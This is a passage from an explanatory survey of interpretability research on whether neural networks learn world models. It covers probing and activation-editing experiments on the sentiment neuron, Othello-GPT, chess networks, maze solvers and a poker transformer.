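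One example is the sentiment neuron, which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found among the 4,096 units of a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. Using this unit alone, they classified film reviews correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% using all the units. They then had the network write reviews with the unit fixed at 1 or −1 throughout. At 1 it wrote favourable reviews ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it wrote mostly unfavourable ones, although these sometimes included favourable sentences. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* calls the unit a "direct dial" for sentiment.

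Here M is the writer's sentiment, g reads a single unit, and h is a person's judgement of whether the resulting text is favourable. The model is only partial because sentiment doesn't determine the next character. The published evidence for the edit is samples of text rather than a success rate, but the effect is easy to see in them. Sutskever, who later made the argument from prediction, co-authored this early editing experiment.

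Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) later questioned the sentiment neuron's importance in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They trained classifiers on the same network's activations and found that leaving the neuron out barely changed accuracy, which went from 91.8% to 91.9% on one set of film reviews. Classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen neurons usually did better than one that used only the sentiment neuron. The network must therefore store a good deal of information about sentiment elsewhere. But these experiments removed the neuron from a classifier's input, not from the network while it was generating text, so they don't conflict with the finding that the neuron influences the text the network generates.

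### Testing a network against an algorithm

Besides testing whether a network uses one representation, researchers can propose a complete algorithm and test whether the network follows it step by step. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm first calculates x + y and then adds z. To test this, the researchers choose a location in the network that might store x + y.

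They then make matched swaps. They run the network on (4, 5, 6), save the activations at that location, and insert them while it processes (1, 2, 3). In the algorithm, the corresponding change is to replace 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, which gives

4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

The network should therefore also give 12. If it didn't use this location, it would give 6, and if the location stored only x, it would give 9. If every pair of inputs gives the right result, and a similar test succeeds for the location that stores z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means each step of the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing either has the same effect.

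Geiger and colleagues also construct a network that adds correctly but fails this test. It calculates x + y, z and x + y + z separately, and only x + y + z affects its output. A probe finds x + y perfectly, but swapping that value doesn't change the output, just as with the bit in Network B.

Trained networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers usually report the proportion that succeed. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this proportion interchange intervention accuracy and uses it to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. This proportion can be well below the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that makes no mistakes on its task but fails some of the swaps for a proposed algorithm.

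Geiger and colleagues applied their method to a BERT model that had been further trained on pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The task was to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A known algorithm solves this task by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. On new pairs, BERT was right 88.5% of the time and an LSTM 46.3%.

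For each step of the algorithm, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the network got right and tried a swap on all million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap matched the algorithm. They found a sizeable group in BERT for almost every step, but much smaller groups in the LSTM. So BERT follows the algorithm on some inputs but not all.

The experiment also compared swaps with probes. One step of the algorithm works out how the two object phrases are related, for instance "bread" and "stale bread". Probes detected this relation at nearly every location tested, whether they were scored by accuracy or by selectivity, but swaps showed that only a few locations stored it in a way that affected the answer.

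BERT had help learning these steps, because its training included the correct relations between matching phrases as separate examples. Without those examples, its accuracy fell to 54.5%. The experiment shows that swaps can locate a computation even when probes detect it almost everywhere, but it is weaker evidence that training on final answers alone would produce such a computation.

The method also needs a restriction like the one on g. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that the function connecting a network to an algorithm may be so entangled that it gives little insight into how the network works.

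### Millière and Buckner's case for interventions

Millière and Buckner argue that disputes about what language models can do are mostly disputes about mechanisms, which test scores can't settle. A model might pass a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs by reasoning about them or by using patterns from similar tests in its training data. They add that a model's mistakes don't always show that it lacks an ability, just as people who make grammatical mistakes when they are tired still know the grammar. The random-walk taxi network, which had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of the taxi, seems to be an example.

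They compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Drawing on mainstream theories in philosophy, they list three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it must be possible for the network to get the thing wrong by having the pattern when the thing isn't there.

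A standard probe tests only whether an internal state carries certain information. Editing the state tests whether that information influences behaviour, provided that the change in behaviour fits the state's supposed content and isn't just what any disturbance to the network would cause. Edits can also give us reason to say that a state misrepresents something. When we change A's bit to 0 while the lamp is on, A behaves as it would if the lamp were off, so we can describe its bit as false. We have no such reason to call B's bit false, because nothing B does depends on it.

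Millière and Buckner make this case for interventions but are cautious about crediting language models with world models. In the Othello experiments, researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to match. Millière and Buckner regard this as tentative evidence that transformers can acquire world models in toy domains. They also accept part of the compression argument, since they think a network may acquire a world model because it improves predictions past a certain point. For a network to acquire a model of the real world, they say, text must contain enough information about that world, and the pressure to predict better must be strong enough to make the network reorganise itself. They think neither condition is guaranteed, and in 2024 they found little evidence that most language models met them.

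### The compression theorist's reply

A defender of the compression argument can accept all this and reply that edits are evidence about a network's mechanism, which may not matter if we only want to know what the network will do. Networks A and B give the same answer to every list of presses, and nobody who uses them will ever flip the bit. It seems odd to say that only A has learned how the lamp works when B will never be wrong about it.

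This is a good reply as long as the two networks agree on every possible input. The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg chose a definition that depends on the network's internal states, and someone who cares only about behaviour could reasonably choose another.

In practice, though, researchers can test a network on only some of its possible inputs. Suppose B's counter can't go beyond 100, and all the tests used fewer presses. The two networks would have identical scores and code lengths, but B would start making mistakes at the 101st press. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say the crucial question is often whether a network will keep performing well outside the test conditions, and here the answer depends on the mechanism.

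The defender can correctly reply that a test with 101 presses would also have revealed the problem, without any edits. But someone has to think of running that test, and a researcher who has found the counter knows which numbers of presses to try. A successful edit has a similar limitation. Flipping A's bit shows that the bit controls the answer in the runs we edited, but not that A will still update the bit correctly after a million presses.

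## Othello: reading and rewriting the board inside a network

The two lamp networks were imaginary, but researchers have run the same kind of test on Othello-GPT, where they can calculate exactly which moves should be legal after an edit.

A game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and black moves first. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move. Suppose black opens with E3, which traps the white disc on E4 and turns it black. White then plays D3, which traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white. Black replies with C4, which turns the disc on D4 black again, so it has changed colour twice although neither player has played on that square.

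Black now has discs on C4, D4, E3, E4 and E5, and white has discs on D3 and D5. The table shows white's legal moves and how they would differ if the disc on C4 were white.

| Disc on C4 | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Black, as in the real game | B3, B5, F3, F5 |
| White, after an edit | F3, F4, F5 |

White can play B3 or B5 only because each move would trap a black disc on C4. If that disc were white, both moves would be illegal, and F4 would become legal because it would trap D4 and E4 against C4. If a network uses its representation of the board, changing C4 from black to white in that representation should make it stop predicting B3 and B5 as legal moves and start predicting F4.

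### What the error rates rule out

Li and colleagues, who introduced Othello-GPT, trained one version on 20 million random games and another on 80% of a set of about 140,000 championship games, in which the players were trying to win. They then checked how often each network's top prediction was an illegal move in games held back from training.

| Network | Illegal top predictions |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% |
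| Trained on championship games | 5.17% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% |
| Trained on random games with one opening removed | 0.02% |

The untrained network's result shows that a network is unlikely to find legal moves by luck. Crude statistics, such as which squares tend to fill up late, can't explain the 0.01% error rate, because many empty squares are illegal at any given moment. The championship result is harder to interpret because, although that network did far better than chance, it trained on less than a hundredth as many games and could have learned a good deal from the habits of strong players.

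The last row reports a test for memorisation. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data. The network still almost never predicted an illegal move in those games, so it can't have been looking them up. Some of the test boards may have occurred in training, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. But the network receives only the moves, so it would still have to treat the different sequences alike.

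Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network trained on random games gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. The network also does slightly worse after a player passes, because the list of moves doesn't record passes. In *How High Is 0.6?*, its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in 98.67% of those after a pass.

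### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify the square as black, white or empty. The table gives the error rate at the best layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would have an error rate of about 47%.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

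Training the network hardly reduced the error of the linear probes, but it cut the error of the two-layer probes from about 25% to under 2%. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues describe an objection this raised, that the probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board.

If a two-layer probe could work out the board from traces of the moves, it should also have done well on the untrained network, but there it was barely better than a linear probe. However, this comparison can't rule out that the trained network computes partial results and the two-layer probe completes them.

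### Rewriting one square

Li and colleagues edited the board inside the network to test whether the network used it. To make the network represent a white disc on C4 after the moves E3, D3, C4, they would proceed as follows.

1. Run the network up to a chosen layer and take the activations at the last token.
2. Apply the probes and calculate a loss, ℒ, that measures how far their answers are from the board we want.
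3. Change the activations slightly in the direction that reduces this loss, and repeat until the probe for C4 answers "white".
4. Run the next layer, edit its activations in the same way, and continue to the last layer.

Each small change in the third step has the form

x′ = x − α ∂ℒ/∂x,

where x stands for the activations and α sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, which normally adjusts a network's weights during training but here changes only the activations.

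The fourth step is necessary because the edit changes only the last token's stream. The next layer can still use attention to read information about the real board from the streams of earlier moves. In one example from Li and colleagues, a probe read the new colour immediately after the edit at the fifth layer, but the old colour after the sixth. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the network no longer reversed it.

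The edits worked best when they started at the fourth layer and covered five layers in all. Li and colleagues think that edits to earlier layers do damage because the network hasn't yet formed a reliable representation of the board there. If the edits start too late, too few layers remain to compute the new legal moves.

They scored each edit by comparing the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's top predictions. Each illegal move among those predictions and each legal move missing from them counted as an error. In our example, three moves are legal after the edit. A network unaffected by the edit would still rank B3, B5, F3 and F5 highest, so its top three would include one or both of B3 and B5, and it would make two or four errors.

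| Edited boards | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The two sets always have the same size, so each illegal move in the network's predictions replaces a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per board over 1,000 boards therefore means about 60 illegal moves. Even if each was on a different board, the network found every legal move for at least 94% of the reachable boards. The same reasoning gives at least 97% for the unreachable ones.

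### Boards that no game can produce

The unreachable boards are the most demanding part of the experiment. The Gradient gives the example of a board with two separate blocks of discs, which can't happen in a real game because every new disc goes next to one already there.

Edits that produce unreachable boards are stronger evidence that the network has learned more than correlations among moves than edits that produce reachable ones. No moves usually follow an unreachable board, so the layers after the edit must have computed the legal moves from something like the contents of the squares. When the edited board is reachable, the edit may instead have made the activations resemble those from another ordinary game, and the network may then have predicted the moves that usually follow in games of that kind.

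Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines through its square, so a large set of local rules could also pass this test. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) identifies neurons that apply such rules. The result therefore doesn't show that the network works out legal moves from the board as a whole.

### Latent saliency maps

Once they could edit a square, Li and colleagues used the method to explain individual predictions. They chose a move, flipped the represented colour of one disc, and recorded how much the probability of the move fell:

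saliency of a square = probability before the flip − probability after it.

Li and colleagues repeated this for every disc and coloured the board to show the results. They called these pictures latent saliency maps because they show which parts of the represented board matter to an output, whereas saliency maps usually show which parts of the input matter.

In our example, a perfect predictor would give each of white's four legal moves a probability of 1/4. To play B3, white needs a black disc on C4 and a white one on D5. Flipping either disc makes B3 illegal, so both squares have a saliency of 0.25. Flipping E3 leaves B3 legal but raises the number of legal moves from four to six, which lowers the probability of B3 to 1/6. E3 therefore has a saliency of 0.08, although the legality of B3 doesn't depend on it. Li and colleagues subtracted the average saliency for the board, which removes some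 of this effect.

The published maps for the network trained on random games highlight almost exactly the discs that make the move legal. The maps for the network trained on championship games also highlight many other discs, which makes sense if it has learned that strong players consider more than legality. These few examples suggest what each network learned to do, but they are not a systematic test.

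The maps also miss some discs that matter. White's F3 is legal because it traps E3 against D3 and E4 against D5, and either trap would be enough. Flipping E3 or E4 alone leaves F3 legal, so neither disc would stand out. When a move traps several discs in a line, the map highlights only the nearest, because flipping one further along still leaves at least one disc trapped.

### "Mine" and "yours"

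Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the board. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the legal moves stay the same if we swap both the colour of every disc and the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues therefore labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

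With these labels, linear probes of the same network were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer. With black and white labels, linear probes had reached 75.0% and two-layer probes 98.7%.

We can see why the labels matter so much with a little algebra. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

| m | t | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
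| +1 | +1 | black |
| −1 | −1 | black |
| +1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | +1 | white |

Suppose a weighted sum am + bt + c is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Its values in the two black rows add up to 2c, so c must be positive. Its values in the two white rows also add up to 2c, so c must be negative, which is a contradiction. So no linear probe could get the colour from m and t, even if a network stored both perfectly.

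A two-layer probe can combine m and t, which is probably how the original probes succeeded. The objection that the probe was computing something was therefore partly right, but the probe probably only had to translate "mine" and "yours" into black and white. The network had already done the difficult part, tracking all the flips.

Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board much more simply. For each square, the linear probe supplies a direction in the activations for "mine", "yours" and "empty". To change a square, they added the corresponding vector p to the residual stream at every layer,

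x′ = x + αp,

where α now sets the strength of the edit. The table gives average errors over 1,000 test cases.

| Change to the square | No edit | Gradient descent | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This matters because gradient descent is a powerful search method and might have found strange activations that satisfied the probes and happened to produce the right moves. Adding a vector gives the researcher much less freedom, since the direction for a given square and label is the same in every game. Together with the linear probes, this leaves little reason to suspect that the board was an artifact of a complicated probe. Like the earlier edits, though, the vectors had to be added at several layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may otherwise use information left over from earlier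 layers, or undo the edit.

A network may not use the categories a person would choose. If a network stored the square of the distance between two objects, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation, a linear probe for distance would do badly, and we might wrongly conclude that the network represented distance in some complicated way. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a world model is missing, because the researcher may have picked the wrong labels.

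### How the network keeps track

The labels also fit how the network processes the moves. Attention is split into units called heads, each of which reads from particular earlier tokens. Nanda and colleagues found heads that read only from moves by the player about to move, and others that read only from the opponent's moves. After the first layer's attention, a probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time.

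Linear probes could also read which discs the latest move had flipped. When Nanda and colleagues chose one of these discs and subtracted the "flipped" direction, average errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore seems to use some information about what has just changed on the board, as well as the board's current state. But it couldn't update one stored board after each move, because information only passes upwards through its eight layers, which are too few for up to 60 updates in sequence.

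### Where and when the network uses the board

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) edited one layer at a time to find out where the board representation affects the prediction. They took a position with two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the network with B played, then changed its activations at one layer to represent the board after A. If the network used the board representation at that layer, its output should then resemble its unedited output after A.

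In a network with eight layers, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, presumably because the network has finished using the board by then. Linear probes were still right 99.5% of the time in those two layers, so someone with only the probe results might have picked them as the best place to look for a world model.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. One with a single layer predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the larger networks. But editing its internal representation of the board did not change its predictions as expected. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer gave results similar to the full eight-layer network's.

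The single-layer network might use its board inside its one layer, even though the board appears to be present but unused. This edit would not have detected that use, because only the last step, a weighted sum, comes after the edit. A weighted sum couldn't work out which discs a move would trap.

The studies differ somewhat about the end of the game. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits had less effect then, and suggest that the network may rely only on surface statistics by that point. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, and do so more often as the game goes on. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be legal, so a simpler rule might be enough to find the legal moves.

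But when Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions from after move 30, average errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They edited several layers at once, which may explain why their edits worked better than those of Hazineh and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves. The board affects its predictions even late in the game, but if they are right, it may not be the only thing that does. Othello-GPT would then not have a causally complete world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it, in which only the board affects predictions.

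### Other language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained each model both with and without pretraining on ordinary text. None of their four tests edits activations.

Two of the tests measure only the models' outputs. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, they failed 2.8% to 6.2% of the time. Pretraining on text often didn't help, and it frequently made the results worse when there was little Othello data.

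The other two tests look at internal representations. Yuan and Søgaard took pairs of models, found a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and measured similarities of 69% to 97% after mapping. They also checked which squares had the most similar representations. In the examples they discuss, the square most similar to the predicted move was next to it on the board.

Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided, but the earlier edits are much better evidence about whether a network uses a board. The new results show that many kinds of transformer can learn the game. However, the comparison between models doesn't include the true board, so two models could be similar because they share the same shortcuts. The compared models were also trained on only 20,000 games. After that little training, models' top predictions on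 random games were illegal between 24% and 38% of the time, so whatever they had in common wasn't enough to play legally.

### Replications in 2026

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, repeated the vector edits on 1,000 new test cases. Average errors were close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. They tried ten strengths for each changed square in each case, which gives an edit more chances to succeed than a single fixed strength would. They also excluded boards with disconnected groups of discs, so their experiment doesn't replicate the harshest test in the original study.

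An ordinary linear probe has a separate direction for each combination of 64 squares and three labels, 192 in all. For their main finding, Lee and colleagues trained a probe that instead learns one vector for each square and one for each label, and combines them. It was also 99% accurate, with just over half as many parameters, and edits based on it worked too. The directions that earlier researchers found therefore seem to be parts of a more orderly representation of the board, in which squares and labels are separate components.

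In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on Othello and on games with altered rules. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player can move next to any of their own discs. Linear probes could read the board in every game. Some networks learned two games at once. In these networks, a probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. Chawla and colleagues used the same edit strength throughout, without adjusting it for each position.

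They also trained a network on ordinary Othello together with a version that scrambled the names of the squares. The probe directions for the two versions had an average similarity of only 0.03. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomised probes rotated in the same way. The network had learned essentially the same board for both versions, although the tokens for each square were different. Correlations among particular tokens seem unlikely to explain this.

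*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers evidence on why a network trained only to predict the next move would represent so much of the board. It compares ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which the activations at each move are trained only to improve the prediction that immediately follows, and not later ones. The myopic network represented the board much less clearly and made worse predictions, which suggests that the board representation develops partly because information computed at one move helps predict later moves. But the myopic network's training was also much less stable, which could account for some of the difference.

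## Chess, mazes and poker

A chess board is harder to represent than an Othello board because pieces move between squares and each square has 13 possible states (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in two colours). Chess also lets researchers ask whether a network represents the players or future moves, and poker adds hidden cards.

### Asking a chess network where the pieces are

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, used only a network's outputs to test whether it tracks the state of the board. They trained transformers on up to 200,000 games in a notation that gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. Given the moves of a game so far, followed by f1, the network has to supply the square that the piece moves to. Suppose a bishop stands on f1 and a pawn of the same colour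 on g2. The answer g1 would suggest that the network has misidentified the piece on f1, since bishops move diagonally, and g2 would suggest that it has missed the pawn.

After 51 to 100 moves, the top prediction was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece the player moved next, and 91.9% for other pieces that could move. The second test is harder because players often had no good reason to move those pieces, so knowing how people usually play helps less. In another version, the training games sometimes named the kind of piece before a move, so the researchers could enter "N" for knight and get a square in reply. The network located a piece of the requested kind 99.6% of the time, even when the player was about to move something else.

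A knight may have moved several times, so the network must have some way to follow it through the game. The network's outputs alone can't show whether it represents the whole board or traces a piece's path only when a prompt calls for it.

### Removing a piece

Earlier edits to an Othello network trained on human games had worked poorly, which raised the possibility that networks form good board representations only when they train on huge sets of random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on 16 million human chess games, 120 times the number in the human Othello data. The networks read the games one character at a time, as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Linear probes on the larger network's activations identified the contents of squares with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained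 network.

For the edit, Karvonen found a piece the network was likely to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the residual stream at several layers. The text of the game stayed the same. Karvonen did this for 5,000 positions, sampled five of the network's moves in each, and checked whether each move was legal on the real board and on a board without the piece.

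| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edit | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% is less impressive than it looks, because the test picks a piece that the network was about to move. A network that only stopped moving the c2 pawn would show much of the same improvement.

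After the edit, 14.6% of the larger network's moves were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the board without the piece. So at least 6.6% of its moves, such as a queen moving to c2, were legal only if the piece was gone. Without the edit, at most 0.1% of its moves were like this. The edit must have changed how the network treated the square, as well as how it treated the pawn.

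The edit was not very precise, since it also made the network's representation of other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen tried a range of edit strengths for each move, at least one strength produced a legal move in about 98% of cases. This is an upper limit because the search used the correct answers.

Balogh and Jelasity reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They tested chess networks against opponents designed to provoke illegal moves, and report that in most of their 24 networks, the board found by a linear probe has no causal role in predicting moves. One opponent always chose the legal move that made the probe's version of the board least accurate. If the network's predictions depended on that board, this should have caused many illegal moves. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, this opponent provoked an illegal move in 54.1% of games, compared with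 67.3% for an opponent that moved at random.

However, their probes read only the last layer. When Karvonen edited the smaller network one layer at a time, 85.5% of moves were legal on the changed board after an edit to the fifth layer. After an edit to the eighth and last layer, 42.5% were legal, about the same as with no edit. As in Othello, the network seems to have finished using the board by the last layer, so the two results are probably compatible.

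### The players' skill

Karvonen's networks also represented the players' skill, as measured by Elo rating. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Skill affects which moves people choose, even though it isn't part of the position, so the result fits Sutskever's argument that a network has to learn about people to predict what they produce.

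To edit this representation, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He then added the difference to the activations, or subtracted it from them, while the network played against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level. The table gives the larger network's win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

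| Start of the game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the network predicts bad moves because the game looks like one between weak players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. If so, adding skill would restore an ability the network already had.

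This edit is harder to interpret than removing a piece. Many kinds of damage could make a network lose more often, so the fall to 11.9% is weak evidence. Damage is unlikely to raise a win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. But the direction might represent something related to skill, such as how orderly the game looks, and changing that could also help after a random start.

### Moves that haven't happened yet

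The networks described so far had to work out the current board from a list of moves. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, receives the board directly. It normally searches through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied this network without the search and tested whether it represents future moves within a single run. This is relevant to transitions because a move two turns ahead depends on how the board will have changed by then.

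Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, white moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and white gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, h4 is the destination of the third move.

Leela has a separate residual stream for each square, so the researchers could swap activations one square at a time. The replacements came from a slightly different position, chosen because the difference changed Leela's output a lot and the weaker network's only a little. At layer 10, a swap at the destination of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, excluding the first move's destination and the square that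 differed between the positions.

They also found one attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first's. Setting that single connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 (from 50% to 18%, for example) in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the lines along which a particular kind of piece moves. Blocking information from the third move's destination in the heads for the relevant piece had an effect at least this large in 60% of puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

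All these edits are swaps or deletions that make the right move less likely. Jenner and colleagues didn't insert a different future move to see whether Leela would choose a first move that led to it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) came somewhat closer, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Disturbing the square of the follow-up to one move often made the other first move more likely, as expected if the network compares the two continuations.

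Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, but they depended heavily on the type of position. For instance, the head that carries information back mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved. A network with a general model of how moves change the board would presumably use it in most positions, so this network seems more likely to have a set of partial models. Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

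Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the solution but the final output didn't. When they repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, the future moves were still represented and still affected the output, so a representation can have a causal role without determining the answer. In 87.3% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. Editing the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

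### Adding and removing connections in a maze

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers to find paths through mazes of up to seven by seven cells. The input lists every pair of connected cells, with a semicolon after each pair, and then gives the start and the target. The researchers studied two networks, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

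The state here is the set of connections, which the input lists explicitly, so the networks have less to work out than in Othello or chess, where they must infer the board. Attention heads in the first layer mostly copy information about the two cells in a pair into the residual stream at the semicolon that follows.

Spies and colleagues looked for the representation of each connection using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Terry, each connection had its own feature. In Stan, each connection had a specific feature together with one shared by all connections, which may explain why earlier edits based on linear probes had failed in maze networks.

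They then tested each connection on 200 examples, switching its feature on or setting it to zero at every semicolon and checking whether the path fitted the changed maze. Adding a connection generally worked better than removing one, and they suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of connections than on their absence.

This asymmetry is evidence only in Terry's case. Testing removal required mazes with an extra connection, and Stan couldn't handle inputs that long even before the edit, so every removal failed. In Terry, a connection removed by the edit is still in the input, so later layers may be able to recover it from the tokens for the two cells. An added connection has no such competing information. Removals might therefore fail because of this second copy of the information, as with the Othello edits that the network reversed when researchers made them at only one layer.

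Adding a connection inside Stan's activations worked in only 35% of cases. Stan could therefore sometimes use an extra connection supplied this way, although it failed when the same connection made the input longer.

### Beliefs about hidden cards

In poker, unlike Othello and chess, even an ideal predictor can't be certain of the state. It would need a belief about which cards the other players hold. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) looked for such beliefs in a transformer trained on over two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em.

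All their results come from probes and plots of activations. They mention edits along probe directions as part of their approach but report none.

| What the probe predicted | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank of a hand, such as a pair | about 98% with a two-layer probe, 80% with a linear one |
| The player's action, with its token hidden | about 80% |
| Chance of winning, with other players' private cards hidden | correlation of 0.59 |

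The probe was most accurate on the rank of a hand, but rank depends only on known cards and involves no belief. The chance of winning is closer to a belief. The probe accounted for about 35% of the variation in it (a correlation of 0.59), and much of this could come from the player's own cards, which are in the input. The signal was also strongest in the early layers, where we would expect information that the network has hardly processed. Kamel and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network, which matters because probes of Karvonen's untrained chess networks were right about 75% of the time.

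A better test would keep a player's cards the same and vary how the opponents bet. If the network represents which cards the opponents are likely to hold, the probe should read a lower chance of winning when they bet heavily. Editing the network to lower that estimate directly should then make it more likely to predict a fold.

### A causal structure among moves

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, use "causal" in a different sense. They ask which moves in a game made later moves possible. In Othello, for example, black might flip a disc and then use it two moves later to trap a line. They model each move as a weighted sum of earlier moves plus a contribution of its own. If x stands for the moves and u for these contributions,

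x = Gx + u, and so x = (I − G)⁻¹u.

G contains the direct influences, and (I − G)⁻¹ also includes indirect ones, such as the first move's effect on the third through the second. Attention also computes weighted sums of earlier tokens, so Rohekar and colleagues treat the last layer's rescaled attention weights as (I − G)⁻¹. They then use statistical tests to recover the direct influences. If knowing the first move doesn't help predict the third once the second is known, they remove the direct link between the first and the third.

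They also calculated a score for how clearly the tests separate real links from absent ones. They tried the method on existing Othello and chess networks trained on human games, using new games of random legal moves. When the score was higher, the networks were more likely to predict a legal move. In Othello, the difference in scores between legal and illegal predictions was statistically significant only for games of 15 to 22 moves.

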